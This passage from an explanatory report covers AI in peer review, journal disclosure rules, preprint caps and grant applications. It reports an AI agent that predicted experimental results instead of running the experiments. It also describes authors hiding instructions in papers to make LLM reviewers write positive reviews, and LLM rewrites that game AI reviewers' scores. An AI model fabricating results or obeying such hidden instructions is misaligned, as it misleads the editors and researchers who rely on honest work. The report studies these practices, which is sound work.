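Real reviews have changed in ways that fit these weaknesses. Wu and colleagues found that reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS now contain more summary and more comments on surface clarity, and less discussion of originality and replicability. According to Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, Ghosh and colleagues found that LLM reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms taken from the appendix rose from 11.3% for the 2026 conference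 to 27.6% for 2027. A review that focuses on the appendix and contains little about originality gives the area chair less help in judging whether the paper should be accepted.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written papers?

In simulations, AI-written reviewing does change which papers are accepted. For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers from ICLR and had an AI agent write papers on the same topics. An AI reviewer then scored both sets, and gave the AI paper the higher score in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. To save time, the agent had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the AI reviewer was preferring papers with made-up results. Human judges did not share this preference. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the AI reviewer's preference mainly to writing style. They also found that it repeatedly gave low scores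 to some human papers that discuss risks or fairness.

Real conference reviews show much less preference for LLM-assisted papers. Sharma and colleagues at first found that LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to all papers, but raised the scores of LLM-assisted papers by an extra 0.38 points. This extra fell to 0.10 points when they compared reviews of the same paper, which could be chance, and it was not significant among papers of similar quality either. They attribute the initial result to LLM-assisted reviewers being lenient towards all weak papers, since LLM-assisted papers are more common among weak submissions. But only 333 papers in the quality comparison were LLM-assisted, so it could have missed a small preference.

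The conference results may differ from the simulations because a person is involved in the reviewing. Most LLM-assisted reviewers presumably choose the score themselves, or at least change one that looks wrong, but a reviewer who copies the LLM's score would pass on its biases.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, showed how authors could exploit those preferences. They gave an LLM 60 papers from ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and told it to rewrite them. No one ran new experiments or checked the changes. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more hedging and more words like "robust", but some added interpretations that the results did not support. The researchers call this "paper laundering", and no current conference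 policy forbids it as long as the authors take responsibility for the text.

### Instructions hidden by authors

Some authors have tried the cruder method of hiding instructions in their papers for an LLM to write a positive review. Russo Latona and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and Baumann and colleagues, citing a report by Gibney, note that scientists were doing it by 2025. The trick can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM and lets its output influence the review.

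Most conferences now forbid hidden instructions and reject papers that contain them. ICML's 2026 call for papers allowed authors to use LLMs for writing and research but made hidden instructions grounds for desk rejection. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on AI-written reviews, because the evidence is in the submitted file, where software can search for it. Laundering leaves no such evidence, because a laundered paper looks like any other paper that an LLM helped to write.

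### Four reviews, fewer opinions

Even if AI reviewers were as accurate as people, several of them could be worth less than the same number of people. Suppose that each of *n* reviewers gives a score equal to the paper's true quality plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The error of the average score then has variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

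With *m* independent reviewers the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviews that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Four reviews with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 4/2.8, or about 1.4, independent reviews. Adding more reviews hardly helps, because the equivalent number, *m*, cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

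| Correlation between errors (*r*) | Four reviews are worth | Upper limit for any number of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.49 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The value 0.6 is only an illustration. The real *r* is hard to measure because a paper's true quality is unknown. The closest figure is from Baumann and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers. This may overstate the correlation between their errors, because scores can also agree when both reviewers recognise a good paper. But the AI scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, which suggests that much of the AI reviewers' agreement comes from shared tastes or mistakes.

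AI reviewers overlap in their criticisms as well as their scores. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured a 21.0% overlap in criticisms between AI reviewers of the same paper, compared with 3.1% between human reviewers. The AI reviewers were three models from three companies, so using different LLMs does not fully remove the overlap.

Gusev looked for the same effect in real reviews. He used an LLM to list the problems each review raised and to match them across reviews of the same paper. He measured overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, the overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third review added 5.46 new problems on average for 2027, down from 6.12 for 2026.

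In the two years together, pairs of reviews that a detector had flagged as LLM text overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs for the same papers. Similar wording explains little of this, because rewriting human reviews with an LLM raised the measured overlap by less than one point. Overlap also rose among unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have reworded an LLM's criticisms. (Gusev's own paper is an example of disclosure, as it states that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all of its text and code.)

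The loss so far is much smaller than the table's worst cases, because most papers don't have four AI reviews. One AI review among three human ones need not reduce independence at all. If 21% of reviews are fully AI-written, as Pangram estimated for ICLR 2026, and they are spread at random, about one paper in five has at least two among its four reviews. When exactly two are AI-written, with a correlation of *r* = 0.6 between them and no other correlation, averaging the four reviews is equivalent to averaging about 3.1 independent ones. If half of all reviews were AI-written and spread at random, more than two-thirds of papers would have at least two.

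### Open use of AI

An area chair who knows which reviews an LLM wrote can allow for the overlap. Conferences have tried using AI openly in two ways that leave the scoring to people.

At ICLR 2025, an LLM gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, as Thakkar and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the program chairs could see. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the suggestions and could ignore them. Of those who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that the updated reviews were 80 words longer than the originals and that evaluators judged them more informative. The evaluators did not know which version was which, so they were not just rewarding the use of AI, although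 they may have favoured length.

Reviewers stay more independent when they draft the review themselves and an LLM then comments on it than when the LLM writes the first draft. By then they have already read the paper and reached a judgement, and the LLM can only comment on what they wrote, for example by pointing out that a criticism is vague. Many reviewers could use the same LLM this way without all raising the same objections.

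For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference published a labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers, using the five-stage system that Biswas and colleagues built. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI review contained no score or recommendation, so it could not directly raise a paper's average score. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

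Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Answering was voluntary and the researchers were evaluating their own system, so these figures may be somewhat biased in its favour.

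Among reviewers and chairs, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Because several people judge each paper, the AI reviews may have influenced a fair number of decisions. The pilot cannot show whether those decisions improved, because every paper received an AI review, leaving no comparison group.

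## Do authors disclose AI use when journals and preprint servers ask them to?

Most authors who use AI do not disclose it, even when a journal requires them to. In early 2025, a detector flagged AI use in about four times as many manuscripts at AACR's cancer journals as authors declared. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have begun to limit what they accept, a measure that works whether or not authors disclose AI use.

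### What journals require

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, issued guidelines that require authors to declare AI use. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have also updated their instructions, and *Science* allows AI help with writing if authors declare it, as He and Bu report in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025).

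He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use of AI, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. Most of the journals that require disclosure ask for a statement in the paper itself, usually in the methods section, and a few ask for it in the submission form or cover letter.

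Journals agree much less on what counts as editing and what counts as writing. For its 2026 annual meeting, AACR let authors use AI to revise or translate their own text and asked for a disclosure sentence if AI had produced new text, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. An author who translated a paper with ChatGPT would have to disclose it under ICMJE's rule but perhaps not under AACR's rule for abstracts.

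Even a single journal's rule can be hard to apply. Matsubara (2025), in *Does a Human-drafted Letter Edited by Chat Generative Pre-Trained Transformer Escape Detection*, notes that many journals allow AI for "readability refinement", which may change 1% or 80% of a draft. An author whose draft changed by 80% could honestly call the AI an editor, although most of the wording would be the AI's.

### Declared and detected use

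The researchers He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, using the word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues had applied to conference reviews. The share rose from 2023 onward, as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one.

That comparison is weak evidence against disclosure rules. Nearly all the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so their rules give authors little reason to use it less. Many authors also write a paper before they choose a journal. A ban did reduce AI use for a while at AACR. Evanko and Di Natale found that the number of flagged reviewers' reports fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after AACR's journals prohibited AI in reviewing, but then started rising again.

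He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Software searched the methods and acknowledgements for terms such as "ChatGPT", and an LLM then checked whether each passage described help with writing. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed such help. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

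He and Bu interpret this ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use. But the word-frequency method estimates the share of text that comes from AI. If many papers each contain a little AI text, the share of papers with some is higher than that estimate, and there would be more than 40 of them for every disclosure.

Other problems make the gap look wider than it is. Many journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references, where a search of the methods and acknowledgements could miss it. Some of the AI text also came from editing that authors did not have to declare. These problems are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Even if He and Bu had missed nine out of ten disclosures, the true disclosure rate in early 2025 would have been about 4%.

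About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so this is roughly what you would expect if policies made no difference to disclosure. The comparison is imprecise because journals with and without a policy may publish different numbers of papers, and because He and Bu did not know when each policy took effect.

AACR has the most useful data, because it required disclosure and also ran a detector, Pangram, on the same manuscripts. In 2024, Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. False positives can explain very little of this, since Pangram flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts (0.2%) submitted before ChatGPT was released.

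Price reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use. In the first half of 2025, the detector Pangram flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors declared AI use in 9% of all submissions. The share of flagged authors who disclosed may be well below a quarter, because some declarations probably came with manuscripts that Pangram did not flag. However, Pangram could not distinguish generated text from translated or edited text, so some authors who disclosed nothing may have believed they had nothing to declare.

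The JAMA Network's medical journals require authors to answer a question about AI use when they submit. Perlis and colleagues found that 2.7% of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 journals between September 2023 and May 2025 declared AI use. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, and 8.2% were for generating or drafting content. Perlis and colleagues did not run an AI detector, but they think underreporting is likely.

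| Journals | Date | Manuscripts or papers with a declaration | AI text detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading journals in all fields (He and Bu) | January to March 2025 | 0.43% | About 17% of text |
| JAMA Network (Perlis and colleagues) | May 2025 | 4.2% | Not measured |
| AACR | January to June 2025 | 9% | 36% of abstracts |

Authors declare AI use more often at JAMA and AACR than in He and Bu's sample. Asking every author directly at submission may encourage disclosure, but the difference could also arise because He and Bu counted only statements in published papers, or because medical authors differ from others.

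### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that many authors don't know the rules or are unsure how much AI use they have to declare. Some also fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work.

Experiments outside publishing support that fear. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 studies in which people judged someone who had or had not disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but did not disappear. It was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a journal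 cannot prevent it by requiring everyone to disclose.

These were not editors judging manuscripts, but Li and colleagues' experiment found lower ratings for manuscripts too. AACR editors rejected manuscripts without review considerably more often when the manuscripts contained AI text. This may only mean that weaker papers contain more AI text, since Evanko and Di Natale did not compare papers of equal quality. Any penalty for disclosure would fall most heavily on authors outside English-speaking countries, who were more than twice as likely to use AI.

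A one-line disclosure of AI use in a journal might do little harm to an author's reputation. In an experiment on news writing, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers' trust declined after a detailed account of how a journalist had used AI, but not after a one-line disclosure. Both versions made readers check sources more often, which is arguably the purpose of disclosure. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with editors or reviewers, though.

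Schilke and Reimann also found that people who use AI lose more trust when someone else exposes it than when they disclose it themselves. An author could still lose less trust on average by staying silent. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, for example, this would be true whenever the chance of exposure was below one half.

At most journals the chance is probably far below that. An editor who wanted to punish an author for not disclosing AI use would have to show that the AI had done more than the permitted editing, and a detector's score cannot establish that. The loss of trust from disclosing AI use may shrink as AI becomes more common, but Schilke and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that they do not know whether it will.

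Workers in other fields also hide their AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a workplace study of 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees said they used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half said they had concealed AI use and presented its output as their own. These figures are self-reported, so they are not comparable with detection rates at journals, but they make it less likely that nondisclosure by researchers is caused by something specific to publishing.

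### Letters to medical journals

Scientists also debate recent papers in letters to the editor. Letters are short, journals usually print them without peer review, and the main medical databases index them, so they are an easy way to lengthen a list of publications. Heidelbaugh, Lee and colleagues (2025), who edit the journal *PRiMER*, describe how a person can now search the literature for new papers, have an AI criticise each one and turn the criticism into a letter.

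*Pandora's Box* recounts how Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd became suspicious of a letter they received about their malaria paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The letter cited their earlier work for claims that work did not support. Its author had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025.

To find out whether this was part of a wider change, Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, in *Robot pen pals*, took these steps:

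1. They downloaded the records of all letters in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, from 2005 to September 2025, more than 730,000 in total.
2. They identified authors whose output had grown unusually fast.
3. They calculated what share of each year's letters these authors had written.
4. They measured how unequally letters were distributed among all authors, using the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The second is the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, so it rises when a few people write a large part of the total.

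The number of letters peaked in 2013, when the index changed its coverage; in 2020, with the pandemic; and in 2023. A small group of authors went from the bottom 5% of letter writers in 2005–2022 to the top 5% in 2023–2025. Both measures of inequality rose sharply from 2023. The group published in 1,930 journals, according to *Pandora's Box*. *The Lancet* printed 175 of its letters and the *New England Journal of Medicine* 122.

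*Pandora's Box* states as fact that these authors used ChatGPT and similar tools. Chaccour and colleagues inferred this from the timing and number of letters, without running a detector on the text. They also selected these authors for rising output, so the group was certain to show a steep rise. Better evidence comes from the inequality measures, which cover every letter writer, and from *The crisis of manufactured scholarship*, which reports that the number of authors with ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376% after AI tools became common.

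Someone could write 80 letters in a year without AI, since that is fewer than two a week. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* says some of these authors also comment competently on unrelated fields, such as tropical medicine and neurosurgery, which is harder to explain without AI. AI is the most likely explanation for much of the surge, but these data don't show how many of the letters an LLM wrote.

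The limited evidence on disclosure is consistent with this. At the JAMA Network, the odds that an author declared AI use were 1.63 times as high for letters as for original research. But letter writers may also be more candid or have less to lose by disclosing.

The new authors took their share of the total largely from other letter writers. Researchers whose papers are criticised also have to spend time on a reply, even if the objection has no substance. A disclosure statement would not prevent either problem, because a letter that credits ChatGPT takes up just as much space and still needs an answer.

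### Limits at preprint servers

Journals are also receiving many more papers. Submissions on one platform grew by 17% in 2025 and 33% in 2026, with the fastest growth at the smallest and least selective journals, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026). Preprint servers are less able to handle such growth because a few moderators, often volunteers, check every submission.

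In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. It turned away papers that proposed or tested AI models or theorised about AI's future, but considered some empirical research on AI in society case by case. Cohen, its director, says the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. A rule based on topic is easy to apply, but this one would have excluded a careful human-written paper on language models and admitted an AI-written one on housing.

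SocArXiv released a policy in March 2026 whose aims include reducing LLM-generated content and encouraging honest disclosure. Moderators rely on their own judgement rather than deferring to automated systems, and Cohen does not promise perfect consistency. He suggests that people with LLM-produced papers try aiXiv, which accepts them.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, chose a limit on numbers. Since 1 October 2026 each person can submit two papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few submitters who went well beyond it. AI has removed that limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap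 while arXiv improves its moderation.

According to theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies. Rejected papers count because they take up moderators' time too, according to 闻乐 (2026), a technology reporter. arXiv's complaints include thin papers and "salami" papers, which split one study into several submissions.

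Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October. That is 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. There is no sign yet that the limit has had a large effect on the total, but one month is too short to judge it, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

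This is not surprising, because the limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. If everyone kept to it, the October papers came from at least 21,076 different submitters. The number of submitters can keep growing, and groups can divide submissions among their members, so four colleagues who take turns could post eight papers a month. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers.

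The submission limit restricts how much of the moderators' time any one person can take. Someone with six thin papers now has to choose two or wait. Disclosure doesn't save moderators' time, because they still have to read a paper whose author admits to using AI. The limit also works on authors who would lie about AI, and it requires no detector, so nobody is falsely accused. NIH's limit on grant applications per researcher has similar advantages.

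However, the limit applies regardless of quality, so a productive researcher has to hold back a third good paper in a month while someone else can still post two worthless ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has made the pace of published science depend on how many hours its volunteers have, when AI tools and laboratory automation let people do sound research much faster. The objection is strongest for researchers working alone, who have no co-authors to submit for them. But if arXiv dropped the limit without adding moderators or better tools, it would have to accept longer delays for everyone or less careful checks.

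A limit also doesn't show readers how an author wrote a particular paper. Avasthi opens her post by disclosing that she told Claude her grievances and ideas, had it organise them into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft wherever she disagreed. Readers learn much more from that than from a disclosure that only names a tool and a purpose such as "language editing".

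## What does AI-written text do to grant applications and their evaluation?

AI text has been common in applications to two major US funders since 2023. Abstracts with more of it resemble recently funded projects more closely, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) they may be slightly more likely to succeed. Applications to many other funders have risen steeply, probably in part because AI makes them quicker to write. There is much less evidence about reviewers, because grant reviews are confidential.

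### Proposals from two universities

Funders rarely publish the proposals they reject. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained every proposal, funded or not, that two large US research universities had sent to NIH or the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. About 4,100 went to NIH and 1,600 to NSF, which funds most fields of science outside medicine. The researchers also collected the public abstracts of all the two agencies' awards from the same years, about 74,000 from NIH and 57,000 from NSF.

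They estimated α, the share of each abstract's text that came from an LLM, with the word-frequency method that Liang and colleagues had used on conference reviews. They took the human word frequencies from 2021 abstracts. To get the LLM's frequencies, they had GPT-3.5 reduce the same abstracts to bullet points and then expand the points into full text.

The estimated share was flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 in both the universities' proposals and the public awards. It was lower at NIH than at NSF. Individual abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two clusters, one near zero and one around 10% to 15%. Qian and colleagues see this as a split between researchers who hardly use LLMs and those who use them substantially.

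The second cluster may be partly an artefact, because the method is unreliable on short texts and an abstract has perhaps a dozen sentences. If one sentence in ten looks like an LLM's, the best estimate of α will be near 10%, even if a person wrote that sentence. Plotting abstracts from before ChatGPT the same way would show how many land in the second cluster by chance.

### Closer to what the agency already funds

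To measure how unusual a project was, the researchers turned each abstract into an embedding. They calculated its average distance from all the abstracts the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked each year's abstracts from 0 to 100, with the most unusual at the top. They related this rank, and later the other outcomes, to α with the equation

outcome = βα + δ·log(funding) + year + field + investigator + error.

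The investigator term controls for whatever stays constant about a person, such as ability or first language, so β comes from comparing abstracts that have more AI text to the same researcher's other abstracts.

β for distinctiveness was negative for proposals and awards at both agencies. Among NSF awards, an abstract at the 75th percentile of α ranked about 5 places lower in distinctiveness than one at the 25th percentile. At NIH the difference was about 4 places.

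Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), an article from the researchers' own business school, describes the AI-assisted proposals as less novel. They may be, but the measure cannot separate ideas from wording. An LLM that rewrites an unusual proposal in standard phrases could move its embedding towards the average without changing the planned experiments. By 2024 the previous year's awards also contained LLM text, so two abstracts could be close partly because they share an LLM's style. Comparing abstracts from 2021 with their GPT-3.5 rewrites would test this. If the rewrites are less distinctive, wording explains at least part of the result.

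### A better chance at NIH?

At NIH, proposals with a high α were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than proposals with a low α. At NSF, there was no significant difference. Among funded projects that started in 2023 or 2024, those with a high α had about 5% more publications at NIH and no significant difference at NSF.

The NIH results appear only when each investigator is compared with themselves. The table gives β, with its 95% margin of error, for a hypothetical change from no LLM text to entirely LLM text. Publications are on a logarithmic scale.

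| Outcome | Controlling for year and field | Also comparing investigators with themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of funding, NIH | 0.06 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.10 |
| Chance of funding, NSF | −0.01 ± 0.14 | 0.02 ± 0.18 |
| Publications, NIH | −0.04 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.13 |
| Publications, NSF | 0.14 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |

There is good reason to prefer the last column, because a comparison between people would hide any benefit if researchers who struggle to win grants use LLMs more. But its margins of error are probably too narrow. The simplest NIH analysis of funding has 1,783 observations and the last one has 5,632, apparently because a proposal with several investigators counts once for each of them. The researchers allowed for similarities between one investigator's proposals, but a proposal entered five times still has only one outcome.

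The difference in funding between the agencies is also uncertain, because the NSF estimate is so imprecise that its margin of error includes an effect as large as NIH's. The difference in publications is clearer, and Kellogg Insight reports that the contrast between the agencies persisted when the researchers looked only at biomedical research.

The design also doesn't show that AI text caused any of the successes. Comparing researchers with themselves removes fixed differences between people, but not differences between one person's proposals. If a researcher uses an LLM to rewrite a rejected proposal in response to its reviews, the new version will have a higher α and a better chance of success, but its better chance may be due entirely to the reviewers' advice. Researchers may also use an LLM to polish the proposals they believe in most. Settling the question would require giving AI help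 to a random half of applicants.

If the effect is real, its cause is unclear. Yifan Qian, the study's first author, says in Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* that the team can only speculate. NIH's reviewers may reward incremental projects that are sure to produce papers, and LLMs may help applicants write proposals of that kind.

The extra NIH publications did not include significantly more papers among the most cited 5% in their field. The estimate was positive but imprecise, and the researchers counted citations only up to November 2025, less than three years after the oldest AI-assisted projects began. It is too early to conclude that these projects produce only minor work.

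### More applications

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected application numbers from 12 funders. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, so most of the growth came after 2024. Wilsdon thinks generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the increase and expects agents to raise the numbers further. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees says that agents reduce the cost of producing one more application to zero.

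Rees and Wilsdon's figures have no comparison group, and they acknowledge in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) that nobody can yet pinpoint AI's role. Applications for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships rose by 14%, while those for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Both schemes are for early-career researchers, who had access to the same chatbots, so the difference suggests that other causes matter too. *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*, from the news site Science|Business, reports success rates as low as 2% in some EU calls and also points to causes besides AI. Growth in applications can also lead to further growth, since a lower success rate leaves more rejected applicants to try again.

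NIH has more direct evidence, though only about a few people. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) says AI tools enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round.

If the number of grants stays the same, a 57% rise in applications cuts the success rate by 36%, and a 142% rise cuts it by 59%. Reviewers then have to make finer distinctions between proposals, and AI-written text may also have made those distinctions harder. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals now score below the quality threshold of 70%, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Munger writes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that scores were very stable from 2018 to 2024.

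Bulla and Mikula attribute the high, near-identical scores to AI-assisted writing, which can make a weak project read like a strong one. The proposals themselves may also have improved, for example because an LLM pointed out a missing control group. Reviewers' use of AI could have the same effect on scores, since AI reviewers tested on conference papers tended to give high scores within a narrow range. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. Either way, a panel with many near-identical scores and few grants will make some nearly arbitrary choices, which is why Bulla and Mikula suggest that funders consider lotteries.

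### Limits on applications

Since the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those with several principal investigators, but not training or conference grants. NIH assigns an application to a year by the round in which its advisory councils consider it, not by the submission date, so the 2027 limit covers deadlines from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

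Like arXiv's cap on submissions, NIH's six-application limit can be enforced without detecting AI-written text. It also affects few people. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. Even if each of them had submitted twelve, cutting them to six would have reduced the total by less than 7%. The limit stops one person from submitting a very large number of applications, but it can do little about growth that comes from many people each submitting one or two more.

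The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across the EU and associated countries, tried a measure that would have affected many more applicants. Its president explained in an open letter on 16 April 2026 that the ERC's 91 panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now receive more than 250 (Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*). The letter doesn't mention AI.

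The ERC already temporarily barred some unsuccessful applicants from reapplying, depending on their grade in the first stage of review, and it planned to extend each ban by a year. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Painful measures’ to limit resubmissions needed, says ERC head* (2026), applicants who received a C in 2024, 2025 or 2026, or a B in 2025 or 2026, could not have applied in the 2027 round under the plan.

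More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter arguing that the bans would penalise good proposals, push people towards safe ideas, and do most harm to young researchers and those in countries with weaker research support. The Transmitter's *European Research Council backtracks on stricter grant resubmission rules* reports that they also asked for another €500 million a year. On 29 April the ERC withdrew the longer bans for its Starting, Consolidator, Advanced and Plus grants. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants and left the rules for 2028 undecided (ERC, 2026).

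NIH's limit is easier to defend because it restricts only people who submit an unusual number of applications. The ERC's bans would have delayed some people by a year even if they had written only one careful proposal without AI. But the protest did not reduce the panels' workload, and Sarah-Maria Fendt, an oncologist who led it, acknowledged that the ERC was "back to the status quo".

### NIH's originality rule

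The policy that introduced the six-application limit also says that NIH won't treat an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI has "substantially developed" it or any of its sections. NIH does not review such applications. Applicants may use AI for limited help, such as reducing administrative work.

If NIH detects AI use in an application only after making an award, it may refer the case to the US Office of Research Integrity and disallow costs, suspend the grant or end it. Universities have passed this risk on to applicants. The University of California, San Francisco, for example, requires principal investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application or any section of it.

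NIH says it will use "the latest technology" to detect AI-generated content, but detectors score wording, and NIH's rule is about where the ideas came from. The notice also sets no threshold for "substantially developed by AI". A high detector score could reasonably prompt questions to the applicant, but ending a grant should require better evidence, such as drafts or invented references.

The rule also makes disclosure risky. In a May 2026 reminder, NIH (2026) advises researchers to describe clearly in their applications how they used AI. An applicant who follows this advice and discloses that an LLM drafted the background section may give NIH a reason to refuse the application, while one who says nothing probably faces little risk.

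Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce". The ERC's president, Maria Leptin, also called a ban on AI-written proposals "unpoliceable" in 2024, according to *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation* (2024). The findings on distinctiveness give some support to NIH's concern about originality, but the average differences are small and can't show that any particular application is unoriginal.

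### Rules for applicants and reviewers

Most funders let applicants use AI and hold them responsible for the result, but forbid reviewers from putting any part of an application into an AI system, according to DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026). The detailed rules differ considerably among four large funders.

| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | No applications or sections that AI has substantially developed (since September 2025) | No generative AI for analysing applications or writing critiques (since June 2023) |
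| NSF | NSF encourages disclosure (since December 2023) | No proposal or review content in tools NSF has not approved (since December 2023) |
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Should declare substantive use; may not generate applications or sections without human involvement (as of July 2026) | Language polishing only, without entering any of the application (as of July 2026) |
| ERC | May use AI help but take full responsibility (since December 2023, updated March 2026) | Polishing and background searches, but no summaries, judgements or first drafts (March 2026) |

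NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) asks applicants to say in the project description how much they used AI, but does not require them to. It bars reviewers from uploading review information as well as proposals, so a reviewer who pasted a draft critique into ChatGPT to correct the English would probably break the rule.

Since December 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct has covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism using AI tools, including in reviews, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. In June 2026, NSF published a draft replacement for its whole policy guide in *Agency Information Collection Activities*. The draft's definition of misconduct no longer mentions AI, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. The omission might change little in practice,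 since researchers are responsible for any invented data they submit, whatever tool produced it.

UKRI, the main public funder in the UK, changed its rules during 2026, so older summaries may be wrong. Under the version of *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* in force on 22 July, applicants should declare uses such as developing hypotheses, analysing data or generating an abstract, but not translating, improving the English or cutting the word count, which need no declaration. They may not use AI in interviews. The rules also ban generating text "without human involvement", but this ban is weak because an applicant who skims an LLM's draft and changes a sentence has arguably been involved.

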